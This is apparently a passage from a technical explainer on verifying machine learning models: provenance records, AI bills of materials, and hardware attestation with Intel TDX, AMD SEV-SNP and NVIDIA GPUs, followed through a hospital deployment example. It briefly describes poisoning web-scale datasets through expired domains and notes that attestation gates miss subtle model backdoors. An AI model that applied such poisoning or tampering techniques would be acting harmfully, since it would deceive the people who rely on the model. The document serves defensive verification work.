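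However, L3 provides weaker assurance for a model than for ordinary software. It requires the external parameters to be complete, but the list of dependencies is only "best effort". A training script could download a second dataset during the run without the platform listing it. The hospital could prevent this by requiring a platform that cuts off network access during training and gives the script only the files on the list.

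SLSA also rates each artifact independently of its dependencies, so a fine-tuned model can reach L3 even if nobody recorded how the base model was trained. The guidelines do not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software. The builder's identity represents all the software, hardware and people that run the build platform. If the supplier owns that platform and no outsider has assessed it, an L3 label depends on the supplier's own claims.

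Training on GPUs is another difficulty. In its proposal, Google could suggest existing platforms, such as GitHub Actions, only for jobs that needed no GPU or other accelerator. It also said that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification has tracks for builds and source code, but none for data or models.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is an inventory. The two main formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. A bill of materials lists contents, such as a model, its licence and its datasets, while a provenance record describes an event. If a court orders the withdrawal of a dataset, the hospital can search its bills of materials to find which of its models used it.

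An unsigned list is poor evidence because anyone with access to the file can edit it. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for signed inventories of AI systems, describes the trust guarantees of the SPDX and CycloneDX extensions as limited and often unverifiable. A signed list may still have wrong or missing entries.

Records of how models were made are often incomplete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39% of the inventories included dataset information, and 25% included training settings. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 had a meaningful one. Several fields, including the one for training information, were empty in every inventory, probably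 because of how the generating program reads model pages as well as what developers leave out.

The program builds its inventory from a model's public page after the model has been made, so it can only copy what the uploader entered there. If the uploader named the wrong dataset, the inventory would list that dataset.

The two kinds of document can be used together. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes signed in-toto statements for claims about training and a CycloneDX inventory for claims about the release, such as the file format and scan results. An automatic gate checks both and then admits the model, blocks it, or holds it for a person to examine. So far this is a design without measurements, and the paper acknowledges that it would not reliably catch a subtle backdoor.

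### Letting the platform write the record

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that writes the training record in place of the trainer and needs no special hardware. The platform accepts a model, a dataset and settings, and runs a fixed training program in an isolated container. It then hashes the files, signs an in-toto record, and produces a signed CycloneDX inventory. The customer cannot log in to the machine or supply code, because such code could falsify the record.

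Writing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training had lasted 13 seconds or 231, which shows that the time needed does not grow with the length of the run. These were small jobs on a single computer, and hashing the hospital's 15 GB would take longer.

The platform is less flexible as a result. It handles only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine learning framework, so the hospital's supplier could not use it to fine-tune a language model. Suppliers can use a new training method only after the operator has vetted it. The platform also accepts a poisoned dataset if its format is valid.

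The hospital must then trust the platform's operator, who holds the signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. That would help the hospital a good deal, since the agency has no reason to lie about which dataset the supplier used, whereas a copy of the platform run by the supplier would help very little.

### Atlas

Intel Labs built a system, described in *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), that tries to avoid trusting the operator as well. Its design assumes that training providers, model hubs and model producers may all be dishonest and may work together. The system has an attestation client on the training provider's machines, a transparency log and a verification service.

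1. The client hashes the base model and the training set, and asks the verification service to check them against the expected hashes in the log.
2. The training program runs inside a TEE, while the client records the settings and the changes to the weights.
3. When training ends, the client hashes the new weights. It signs these hashes and its description of the system with a key that the TEE generated.
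4. The client puts the hash of each input's own record into the new record, then sends it to the log.

The last step links the records more strictly than in the hospital example. There, two people could each sign a record with a41f as its output, and record 2 would match either one. In Atlas, record 2 would contain the hash of one particular record 1, so nobody could later replace that record with a different one.

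The verifier of a finished model first checks the signatures and file hashes, then the TEE's evidence about the system, and finally the earlier records, as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

The trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the training run from the provider's staff, and the log protects the finished record from later changes. Without the TEE, a supplier could submit a false record, and the log would preserve it.

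The prototype works with Kubeflow, a system for managing machine learning jobs, and uses Intel TDX as its TEE and an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor as its log. Its records follow the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which first became popular for tracing the origin and editing of news photographs. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats datasets and model files as "ingredients". Unpacking a compressed dataset changes its hash, so the record of the unpacked file can list the compressed file as an ingredient.

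Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two pipelines. One covered BERT, an older language model, from fine-tuning to deployment. The other fine-tuned BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. That pipeline used two base models of roughly two billion parameters each.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Extra training time | Under 8% in all tests, mostly from generating records |
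| Verification time | Grew in proportion to model size |
| Effect of caching and parallel checks | Cut verification time by up to 50% |

An 8% overhead would add 48 minutes to a ten-hour run, which a supplier could accept. But Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary and give percentages without the underlying times, so it is hard to say how much time a larger job would take. Atlas also lacked full support for attesting GPUs and for training spread over several machines. A supplier would almost certainly use GPUs to fine-tune the hospital's model, which has about 7.5 billion parameters at 16 bits each. For convenience, the prototype's verifier runs inside the client, at the provider whose work it checks, so a hospital would want to run its own verifier.

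Intel Labs has since released part of the system as a free command-line tool. In *New Atlas CLI Open Source Tool Manages Machine Learning Model Provenance*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller describe a user running it after fine-tuning to create a signed record and link it to earlier ones. The TDX evidence is optional. Without it, the hospital again has to trust the supplier's claims, although they are recorded in a better format. Version 0.3.0 of *Atlas CLI* can also produce OMS signatures, but it still comes with a warning against using it in production.

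Vandendriessche and colleagues object that Atlas depends on particular hardware, that it does not produce a standard bill of materials, and that Intel's TEEs have a history of side-channel flaws. These objections are fair, but their own platform requires the hospital to trust its operator completely. If an independent body runs the platform and the supplier's method fits the platform's fixed program, the platform seems the simpler choice. A supplier that needs to run its own code on a rented machine has more use for a TEE that measures the training step.

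### Missing steps, private data and moving datasets

Even a perfect recorder covers only the steps that happen while it is running. The hospital's chain starts with the base model, and the developer may never have recorded which web pages, books and code went into it. The supplier cannot fill that in later. A gap in the middle of a chain can be detected because a hash fails to match, but a chain that starts late looks complete, so the hospital should write down where its chain begins. It could refuse every model without pretraining records, but so few developers even name their datasets that it would probably have little choice left.

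The supplier cannot publish the discharge letters. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends binding a record to such data through identifiers and hashes instead of exposing the data. An inspector with legal access can then hash the letters on the supplier's premises and compare the result with the hash in the record.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, goes further and hashes each document separately into a Merkle tree, with only the root in the signed record. The supplier can then prove to an inspector that one letter was in the collection without showing the others. Because discharge letters follow templates, someone might guess a letter's exact text and confirm the guess from its hash. Adding a long random value to each letter before hashing prevents this. The supplier can use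 the same kind of proof to show a patient that her letter was in the collection, but not to show that it was absent.

Sharif's proposal links records of a model's training data, weights, quantization, deployment and each answer. The quantization record includes the rounding error for every layer, so a checker can reject a conversion with unusually large errors. This would catch crude tampering, but probably not the tiny edits that Liu and Tsai tried. In the sample record for training data, the issuer also states that all the data is licensed, but a checker again has only the issuer's word for this.

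The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft dated March 31, 2026. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and publication does not mean that the IETF has reviewed or adopted it. Sharif intended the draft for the standards track, but it is not a standard, so a supplier that advertises compliance with it is not showing that it meets one. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, and this version expired on October 2, 2026.

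Some datasets also change after being recorded. Large collections of images or text often consist of a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put different content there. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites research that found poisoning a web-scale dataset practical for $60. A record that contains only the dataset's name or the hash of the list would be the same before and after the attack.

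SLSA's format deals with a similar problem in source code. When a job asks for the "main" version of a program, which changes from week to week, the platform records the exact version it received. A training platform can likewise hash the data it downloads, though this does not help if an attacker altered the data before the download. If the data changes later, the hash will no longer match, but the original cannot be recovered from the hash, so the supplier has to keep a copy for as long as anyone may want to check the record.

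## How a server produces a signed report of its hardware and software

Provenance records end with the file the hospital uploads to its rented server. The cloud operator controls that machine, so evidence of what is running there must come from components the operator cannot alter. On current servers, the main processor signs one report and each GPU signs its own.

### Measured boot and the extend rule

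Measured boot is the start-up process described earlier, in which each stage hashes the next before running it. Secure boot is a separate feature that blocks any component without an approved signature. Measured boot lets a bad component run but keeps a record of it that the component cannot remove.

An ordinary log would not be enough, because whatever software ran last could edit it. Each stage therefore also enters the hash in a register in protected hardware. Software cannot write a value of its own choosing to this register. It can only extend the register:

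new register = H(old register || H(component))

The sign || joins two strings end to end. The register starts at zero and keeps the same length however many components load.

A toy version of the rule is new = (3 × old + component) mod 100, where "mod 100" keeps the last two digits. In this example, 12 represents the bootloader and 45 represents the kernel.

| What loads | Register after the first component | Register after the second |
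|---|---|---|
| Bootloader 12, then kernel 45 | 12 | 81 |
| Kernel 45, then bootloader 12 | 45 | 47 |
| Bootloader 12, then an altered kernel 50 | 12 | 86 |

Reversing the order of the two components gives 47 instead of 81, and altering the kernel gives 86, so the result depends on both content and order.

The toy rule lets an attacker who has loaded the altered kernel return the register to 81 by loading a third component, 23, because 3 × 86 + 23 = 281. A cryptographic hash prevents this. With SHA-384, which Intel uses, finding a component that restores the expected value would take about 2^384 guesses.

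The server also keeps an event log that lists each component, because the final value does not show which components loaded. The log needs no separate protection, since anyone who replays an edited log gets a different final value.

### An Intel TDX report, step by step

Intel calls a confidential virtual machine a trust domain. Its protection depends on the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a processor mode isolated from the hypervisor. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but it must call the module to make each change. Intel's specification for the module (2025) gives the sequence of calls.

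1. The hypervisor creates the virtual machine and adds the first pages of memory, which typically contain a virtual BIOS, the program that starts the operating system. It selects an encryption key for this memory by number and never sees the key itself.
2. The TDX module records the initial contents and configuration. When the hypervisor declares the virtual machine complete, the module fixes the result in a field called MRTD. A hypervisor that slipped in a modified BIOS would get a different MRTD.
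3. The virtual machine starts and loads everything else. Each stage extends one of four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, with the hash of what it loads next.
4. Software in the virtual machine requests a report and may supply 64 bytes of its own, called report data. The processor puts these bytes together with the measurements of the virtual machine and of the TDX module. It then adds a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can compute or check without a secret key. The key stays inside the processor.
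5. The virtual machine passes this internal report through the hypervisor to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program on the same server. The enclave runs in SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program. It uses a processor instruction to check the code, which fails if the hypervisor has edited the report. It then signs the contents, and the result is the quote.

The hospital cannot check the internal report because it does not have the processor's secret key, but it can check the signature on the quote. The private key that produces this signature stays in the enclave, outside the virtual machine. An intruder who takes over the virtual machine can therefore request reports about that machine but cannot sign reports about others.

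Step 3 covers most of the software, because usually only the virtual BIOS is present at launch. A report with the right MRTD but empty run-time registers would therefore show very little about the operating system. The run-time registers work like those in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs, according to Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain*.

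The quote also contains settings that affect confidentiality. One attribute shows whether the virtual machine started in debug mode, which lets outside software inspect it. The hypervisor could choose that mode without changing any program. Another field holds a hash identifying any helper virtual machines with special access, such as the one that moves a running virtual machine to another server.

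The operator also installs the TDX module, so the module has to be measured too. An Intel white paper describes a loader that records the module's hash and security version in hardware registers before the module runs. The quote includes both values, so a verifier can tell Intel's module from a modified or outdated copy.

### The key that signs and the key that vouches for it

The quoting enclave signs with an attestation key that it generates itself. A remote party has no reason to trust a key that a program on a rented server has just created, so a second key, the provisioning certification key (PCK), must certify it.

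According to documentation from enclaive, a confidential computing company, the quoting enclave sends the public half of its attestation key to another Intel enclave on the same machine. That enclave checks that the quoting enclave is genuine, then signs the public key with the PCK. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave out the attestation key when they write in their background section that the quoting enclave generates the quote with the PCK.

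Intel issues the certificate for the PCK when the operator registers the server. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that the BIOS prepares a list of the server's processors and includes in it platform keys that only Intel's registration service can decrypt. The service uses this list to check that the processors are genuine before issuing the certificate. The operator has to register the server again after adding or swapping a processor.

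The chain from Intel to the quote therefore runs as follows:

Intel's root certificate → PCK certificate → attestation key → quote

Having two keys lets the enclave replace its attestation key without asking Intel for a new certificate. But an attacker who steals either key can forge quotes, using the attestation key to sign them directly or the PCK to certify any number of new attestation keys.

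### AMD's equivalent

On AMD servers, firmware on the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the chip, measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the report. AMD's design therefore needs no quoting enclave.

The usual signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), the firmware derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from the TCB version. A firmware update therefore produces a new key, and AMD certifies the key for each version. Cloud providers can instead use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which AMD issues to the provider. A report signed with a VLEK identifies the provider's fleet rather than the individual chip.

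SEV-SNP also accepts 64 bytes of report data. It has no counterpart to Intel's run-time registers, so operators commonly run a virtual TPM inside the protected machine to record what loads after launch. The hospital then also depends on the virtual TPM's software.

### What the GPU reports

The GPU must have the patient records and weights unencrypted to compute on them, but the data travels to the GPU over PCIe, a connection inside the server that the operator could tap. Basic TDX also gives devices no access to protected memory. Software in the virtual machine therefore encrypts the data and places it in a shared buffer. The GPU then fetches and decrypts it.

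NVIDIA has published little about how its part of the process works, and most of the code is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the process for the H100 by monitoring NVIDIA's drivers and comparing the results with the company's patents.

The GPU starts with its own secure boot. A separate security chip, if the board has one, helps authenticate the first firmware, and each later stage must carry a valid NVIDIA signature. NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into every GPU at the factory. The GPU derives an attestation key from its secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate.

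Next, the GPU and the virtual machine set up an encrypted session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for communication with hardware devices. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine negotiates a master secret with the GPU. On the H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret, with separate keys for commands, memory transfers and each direction of traffic. The hypervisor cannot read the encrypted traffic it carries.

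Software in the virtual machine then asks for the GPU's report. It first checks a chain of five certificates ending at NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root in case somebody has tampered with the driver. The signed report has 64 records with hashes of firmware and configuration. Another block gives the versions of the driver and the video BIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The report also lets a verifier confirm that the GPU is in confidential mode, in which a firewall keeps the host away from protected GPU memory and most control registers. When Gu and colleagues tried to read the H100's control registers from the host in this mode, 99.78% of the 4.2 million positions returned zero. Another 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what they all do.

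| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the starting state | TDX module | Secure Processor firmware | The GPU's boot code and security processors |
| Records software loaded later | Four run-time registers | A virtual TPM, if the operator adds one | Nothing about the user's programs or model |
| Signs the report | Quoting enclave | Secure Processor firmware | The GPU |
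| Signing key | Attestation key generated by the enclave | VCEK or VLEK | Attestation key derived from a fused secret and firmware measurements |
| Vouches for the signing key | PCK, certified by Intel | AMD's certificate chain | Device identity key, certified by NVIDIA |

### Why the two reports belong together

A TDX quote does not by itself cover the GPU. The operator could attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off, and the virtual machine's measurements might look the same. A GPU report can show that the GPU is a genuine H100 with approved firmware, but not which virtual machine is using it. That virtual machine might run software that copies every patient record to the operator.

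The GPU's protection also depends on the virtual machine, because the driver runs there alongside the hospital's other software and negotiates the session keys. An intruder in the virtual machine could therefore use the GPU just as the hospital does. An NVIDIA configuration guide, *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, specifies that the driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine and not on the host.

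Different verifiers usually check the reports. Intel describes an arrangement with two independent verifiers, one for the TDX quote and another, run by NVIDIA, for the GPU. Approval from both does not prove that the two devices are working together, because an operator could present a report from a GPU in another server. Chantasantitam and colleagues link the devices by having measured code in the virtual machine include the GPU's attestation token among the values that the TDX quote covers. They also rely on the SPDM session to tie later traffic to the GPU that the virtual machine checked.

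### Newer GPUs and systems with several GPUs

Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, was NVIDIA's first with confidential computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, which sits inside the chip package, or protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Data passing between H100s therefore has to take a slower, encrypted route through the host. According to the paper, the next generation, Blackwell, adds both protections, though no cloud provider offered Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode when the paper was published.

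By mid-2026, Asad and Grunseid could run models across eight Blackwell B200 GPUs with encrypted NVLink (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). However, the switches between the GPUs cannot send the same data to several GPUs at once in confidential mode, so software that depends on this feature has to use another method.

Larger systems have more parts to attest. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers sixth-generation NVLink switches, network cards and data processing units, all of which can produce SPDM reports. In NVIDIA's rack-sized systems, the GPUs and switches are in separate trays. Each attesting component has its own key and certificate chain, according to NVIDIA's documentation. An IETF wiki description of NVIDIA's reference-value service lists separate files for GPU drivers, video BIOS versions,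 network cards and switches.

A customer who needs eight GPUs therefore has to collect eight GPU reports, the processor's quote, and possibly reports from the switches. The hospital should avoid this by renting one GPU unless demand requires more, since its 15 GB model fits easily in the 80 GB of a single H100.

### How the model gets into the report

Nothing described so far identifies the hospital's model. The weights arrive on the server's disk after launch, and the TDX module does not hash them. The GPU's report covers firmware and configuration, so it is the same for every model. Neither report would show that the operator had substituted a cheaper model.

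To close this gap, software that the report already covers has to hash the weights. Suppose the supplier writes the inference program, and the operating system extends a run-time register with that program's hash before starting it. The program then does the following:

1. It copies the weights from disk into protected memory.
2. It computes the SHA-384 hash *h* of the copy.
3. It extends a register, so that new RTMR3 = SHA-384(old RTMR3 || *h*).
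4. It sends the same copy to the GPU.

The program must hash the copy in memory because the operator controls the disk. If the program hashed the file on disk and then read it again, the operator could supply a different file the second time.

Recent versions of Linux make step 3 simple. Documentation for the Linux kernel (2025) lists each register as a file, and a program extends the register by writing exactly 48 bytes, the length of a SHA-384 hash.

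Linux can also measure files automatically with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Intel's paper on run-time integrity adapts IMA to the TDX registers, using kernel changes that, according to the paper, may never become part of standard Linux. IMA's policy determines which files it measures. One built-in policy measures every program that runs, but measures other files only if the administrator account opens them for reading. If the inference program runs under an ordinary account, as security guides usually advise, that policy would measure the program but not the model's weights.

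The second way into the report is the 64-byte report data field. A nonce and several hashes do not fit in 64 bytes, so the program can hash them together:

report data = SHA-512(nonce || hash of the weights || hash of the GPU report)

The result is 64 bytes long. The server sends the three values with the quote so a verifier can repeat the calculation. Chantasantitam and colleagues use this field in *PAL\*M* for the requested operation, the challenge, and the hashes of inputs and outputs.

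A register keeps its history until the virtual machine restarts, so an intruder who arrives after the weights have loaded can add an entry but cannot remove the earlier one. But the program requesting each report chooses new report data for it, so an intruder with permission to request reports could enter the hash of the approved model while running another. Sardar and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP firmware includes these bytes in the signed report without interpreting them. The hospital would be better off using a register for the model, which should stay the same all day, and report data for values that change with every request.

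TDX also has fields for configuration and owner identifiers, which nobody can change after launch. The supplier could put the expected hash of the model in one of them. That would only record which model should load, so the inference program would still have to hash the weights and compare the two hashes.

In every variant, the model's hash is only as reliable as the program that computed it. If the operating system started that program without measuring it, the program could write any hash.

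Hashing the model takes longer than producing the reports. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model, on a server with TDX and an H100 GPU. Hashing took about 28 seconds, and producing the TDX and GPU evidence took about one second. Attestation increased the total time for a single question from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. The increase was about the same for a session of 50 questions, from 227 to 256 seconds, because the system hashed the model only once. A hospital that hashes its model each time the server starts would hardly notice the delay.

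### What these reports take for granted

Even if every signature is valid, a report can be false when one of the following assumptions fails.

Attestation assumes that the chips and firmware work correctly. Gu and colleagues found that one command channel between the virtual machine and the GPU encrypts the commands but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. An operator could change that data to repeat, reorder or drop commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, but could not assess some other channels because the software is closed. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while signalling success. Software that used those numbers might create a key that an attacker can guess, and the attestation report would still look normal.

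**Secret keys.** Someone who extracts a key from a genuine processor or GPU can sign a report about a machine that does not exist.

Attestation assumes that the manufacturers are honest. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA decide which keys to certify and which firmware to sign. If one of them certified a false key, by choice or under a government's order, the hospital could not detect it. A server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU needs both companies to be honest, because each certifies only its own part.

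**Limited physical access.** NVIDIA's design is meant to protect against an operator who taps the PCIe connection or removes a GPU, but not one who opens the chip package to probe the memory inside, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude all physical attacks from their threat model. The hospital should therefore ask its provider which physical attacks the guarantee covers.

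### What confidential mode costs

The GPU calculates almost as fast in confidential mode as outside it. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's B300, a later Blackwell GPU, and found a difference of about 0.2%. The delay comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, where every command and transfer must be encrypted.

Asad and Grunseid measured the delay on B200 GPUs, where sending one piece of work to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter language model sent about 185 pieces of work for each step of text generation. The delays added 2.28 milliseconds to a 4.51-millisecond step, which cut output by a third. Software can avoid most of this by recording the whole sequence of work once and submitting it as a single unit. In a synthetic test, that reduced the slowdown from a factor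 of 2.41 to 1.04.

This explains why published figures range so widely.

| Set-up | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, 72-billion-parameter model, adapted software | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, tuned | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
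| Eight B200s, same model, tuned | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300, text generation with a dense model | 13–22% | *The Serialized Bridge* |
| B300, serving a mixture-of-experts model | Up to 25% | *The Serialized Bridge* |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, the unit of text a model produces, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Encryption slows training on eight GPUs more than it slows tuned text generation because the GPUs exchange so much data over NVLink during training.

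Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company that benefits from the low figures. But they also published the 39% loss and ran each comparison on the same machine, which makes their account of the causes credible. Such tests are easy to get wrong. One of their early runs showed a 16% loss for a workload whose true loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a faulty state.

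The first row of the table is closest to the hospital's case. With 64 requests running at once, output fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. If a discharge letter has 500 tokens, the slower rate is still more than 13 letters a second, far more than a hospital needs.

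## Checking a hardware report

The hospital's server can now produce a TDX quote and a GPU report. Before the hospital sends any patient records, a verifier has to compare both with values it obtained elsewhere. Intel groups the checks on a quote into those on the signature, the TCB versions, the measurements and the report data. A careful verifier makes nine checks across the quote and the GPU report, and skipping any of them allows a particular attack.

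### Nine checks in order

The signature comes first, because until it passes, the operator could have made up every other field.

| Check | Attack it stops | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificate chain | A program with no TEE signs an invented report | The chain ends at an unknown root, or a signature does not match |
| 2. Revocation | Someone signs with a key stolen from a genuine processor | A certificate appears on the manufacturer's revocation list |
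| 3. TCB version and status | The operator runs old firmware with a known flaw | A status such as "OutOfDate" |
| 4. Debug flag | The operator starts the virtual machine in a mode that exposes its memory | The debug bit is 1 |
| 5. Launch measurement | The operator alters the virtual BIOS | MRTD differs from the reference value |
| 6. Run-time registers | Someone changes the kernel, its start-up options or the model | One of the four registers differs |
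| 7. GPU report | The operator attaches a fake GPU, or a real one with confidential mode off | A bad signature, an unapproved version or the wrong mode |
| 8. Nonce | The operator replays a report from before an intrusion | The nonce is missing or belongs to an earlier request |
| 9. Report data | The operator swaps in a GPU report or public key from another machine | The 64 bytes do not match the verifier's own calculation |

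The verifier should use its own copy of Intel's root certificate, since an operator who supplied the root could also supply a matching certificate chain. It also needs recent revocation lists. Intel's lists expire 30 days after download, so a verifier that refreshes them only when they expire could accept a stolen key for weeks after Intel revoked it.

When a run-time register is wrong, the verifier has to search the event log for the entry that differs. *Kettle* (2026), a design for signed records of software builds, points out that the measurements must cover the kernel's command line, which contains the options the kernel starts with. Otherwise the host could change those options unnoticed, including the one that selects which files IMA measures on Linux.

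In a server with eight GPUs, each GPU's report has to pass. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the US research organisation MITRE, calls for rejecting the whole machine if one GPU fails. It also calls for computing the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's, so that both reports are tied to the same request. The operator could still pass the nonce to a GPU elsewhere, so the quote also has to cover the GPU's report.

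TDX has no separate field for a nonce, so the server hashes it into the report data together with the hashes of the weights and the GPU report. A mismatch shows that at least one of the three values is wrong, but not which one.

### A report that fails once

Suppose the hospital requests a report in December 2026 from a server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor and one H100. The hashes and the nonce below are invented and shortened.

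| Check | Expected | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Ends at Intel's root | Ends at Intel's root | Pass |
| Revocation | On no list | On no list | Pass |
| TCB version | TDX module 1.5.24 or later | TDX module 1.5.16 | Fail: OutOfDate |
| Debug flag | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| MRTD | 7a1c | 7a1c | Pass |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | b20f, 91d4, 3c68, e5a7 | b20f, 91d4, 3c68, e5a7 | Pass |
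| GPU report | Genuine H100, confidential mode on | Genuine H100, confidential mode on | Pass |
| Nonce | 4d92 | 4d92 | Pass |
| Report data | 0be3 | 0be3 | Pass |

The version numbers are real. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists module 1.5.24 as the fix, on this processor family, for flaws that Intel disclosed in February 2026. They include out-of-bounds reads and writes, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it.

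The one failure in nine matters because the TDX module supplies several of the other values. If an operator could take control of the old module, the debug flag and the measurements might be false even though the signature is valid. The hospital should withhold its records until the operator updates the module, or knowingly accept the risk for a fixed time.

### How a repaired flaw changes the accepted version

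When Intel learns of a flaw in the TCB, it publishes a fix and in most cases raises the version that verifiers should demand. It calls this process TCB recovery and aims to do it twice a year. Each component has a security version number, which Intel can increase when an update closes a security hole. The verifier compares the server's numbers with a signed list from Intel and arrives at a status. Intel's *Platform TCB* defines the main ones:

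| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The server has the latest fixes, and no known advisory applies |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The server has the latest fixes, but the customer's software must also change |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The server has the latest fixes, but a hardware setting leaves a flaw open |
| OutOfDate | The server lacks some fixes |

For some flaws, Intel returns "ConfigurationNeeded" if hyper-threading is on, a setting that lets one processor core run two tasks at once.

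The hospital could easily miss the failure in its report. Intel makes each new list available as "early" on the day it discloses the flaws and as "standard" twelve months later. Verifiers get the standard list by default, according to Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. The February 2026 fixes enter the standard list on February 10, 2027, so in December 2026 the hospital's server is out of date by the early list but up to date by the standard one. An administrator who never changed the setting would see nine passes, even though the flaws had been public for ten months.

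The delay exists because operators cannot patch every server in a day. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, applies new lists immediately, and Intel says that statuses other than "UpToDate" are relatively common after a recovery. A customer who refused all of those servers might have nowhere to run its model. One of Intel's sample policies therefore accepts an out-of-date server for seven months from the date of its old TCB level. If the hospital's server has the TCB level from the recovery of August 12, 2025, the policy stopped accepting it on March 12, 2026, about a month after the February fixes came out. Because recoveries happen roughly every six months, this policy gives operators about one month to install each set of fixes.

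How quickly an operator can update an out-of-date server depends on which component is faulty. The operator can replace the TDX module without stopping the server if the hypervisor supports it, and otherwise has to restart. A BIOS update always requires a restart, then a new registration with Intel and a new certificate. According to Intel, once it stops servicing a processor, that processor can no longer get a positive result after the next recovery.

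The status can also be wrong or late. In 2025 Intel's service required a BIOS update for certain processors when a microcode update loaded by the operating system should have been enough, which Intel attributed to an oversight. Intel also released microcode for a flaw in its Xeon 6 processors while the matching recovery was still only planned. Until such a recovery takes place, the status is the same for a repaired server and a vulnerable one. New flaws also keep appearing. In August 2026 Intel (2026) disclosed another set in the TDX module and rated them high severity.

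### Where reference values come from

Intel and NVIDIA supply signed reference values for their own firmware, but the values for the operating system, inference program and start-up options have to come from the supplier that built them. That supplier could get a program that leaks data approved by including its value in the list.

To rule that out, somebody has to read the source code and show that the measured program came from it. The usual way to show this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets identical bytes and therefore the same measurement. Most builds are not reproducible by default, because a compiler may insert the date or the name of its working folder, and file systems may list the source files in different orders.

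*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE applications from cloud marketplaces and a public list of open-source projects.

| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| Examined | 115 |
| Had both source code and a reference measurement or finished program | 27 |
| Compiled without the developers' help | 25 |
| Gave the right measurement, using public instructions alone | 7 |
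| Gave the right measurement after the developers helped | 3 more |

More than 90% failed, most of them before anyone could try a build. The sample is mainly SGX software, so it is weaker evidence about confidential virtual machines. Still, only four of the fifteen AMD SEV-SNP applications and none of the three TDX applications succeeded. For one TDX application, the launch measurement and one run-time register matched the official release, but the other three registers did not, and the developers never explained why. A hospital using that software could not have completed the sixth check, because it could not have told whether the difference was harmless or a backdoor.

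When Wilde and colleagues could find why a build did not match, the cause was usually mundane. Microsoft's CCF framework matched once its developers disclosed the folder where their system had compiled it. The SGX versions of MongoDB and NGINX create a new certificate in every build, so no two builds can match. Tools that fix the version of every dependency appear to help. Three of seven non-academic projects that used one were reproducible, compared with three of 57 that named no build system. Ten of the twelve developers interviewed did not prioritise or even consider reproducibility, so the main obstacle seems to be lack of interest more than technical difficulty.

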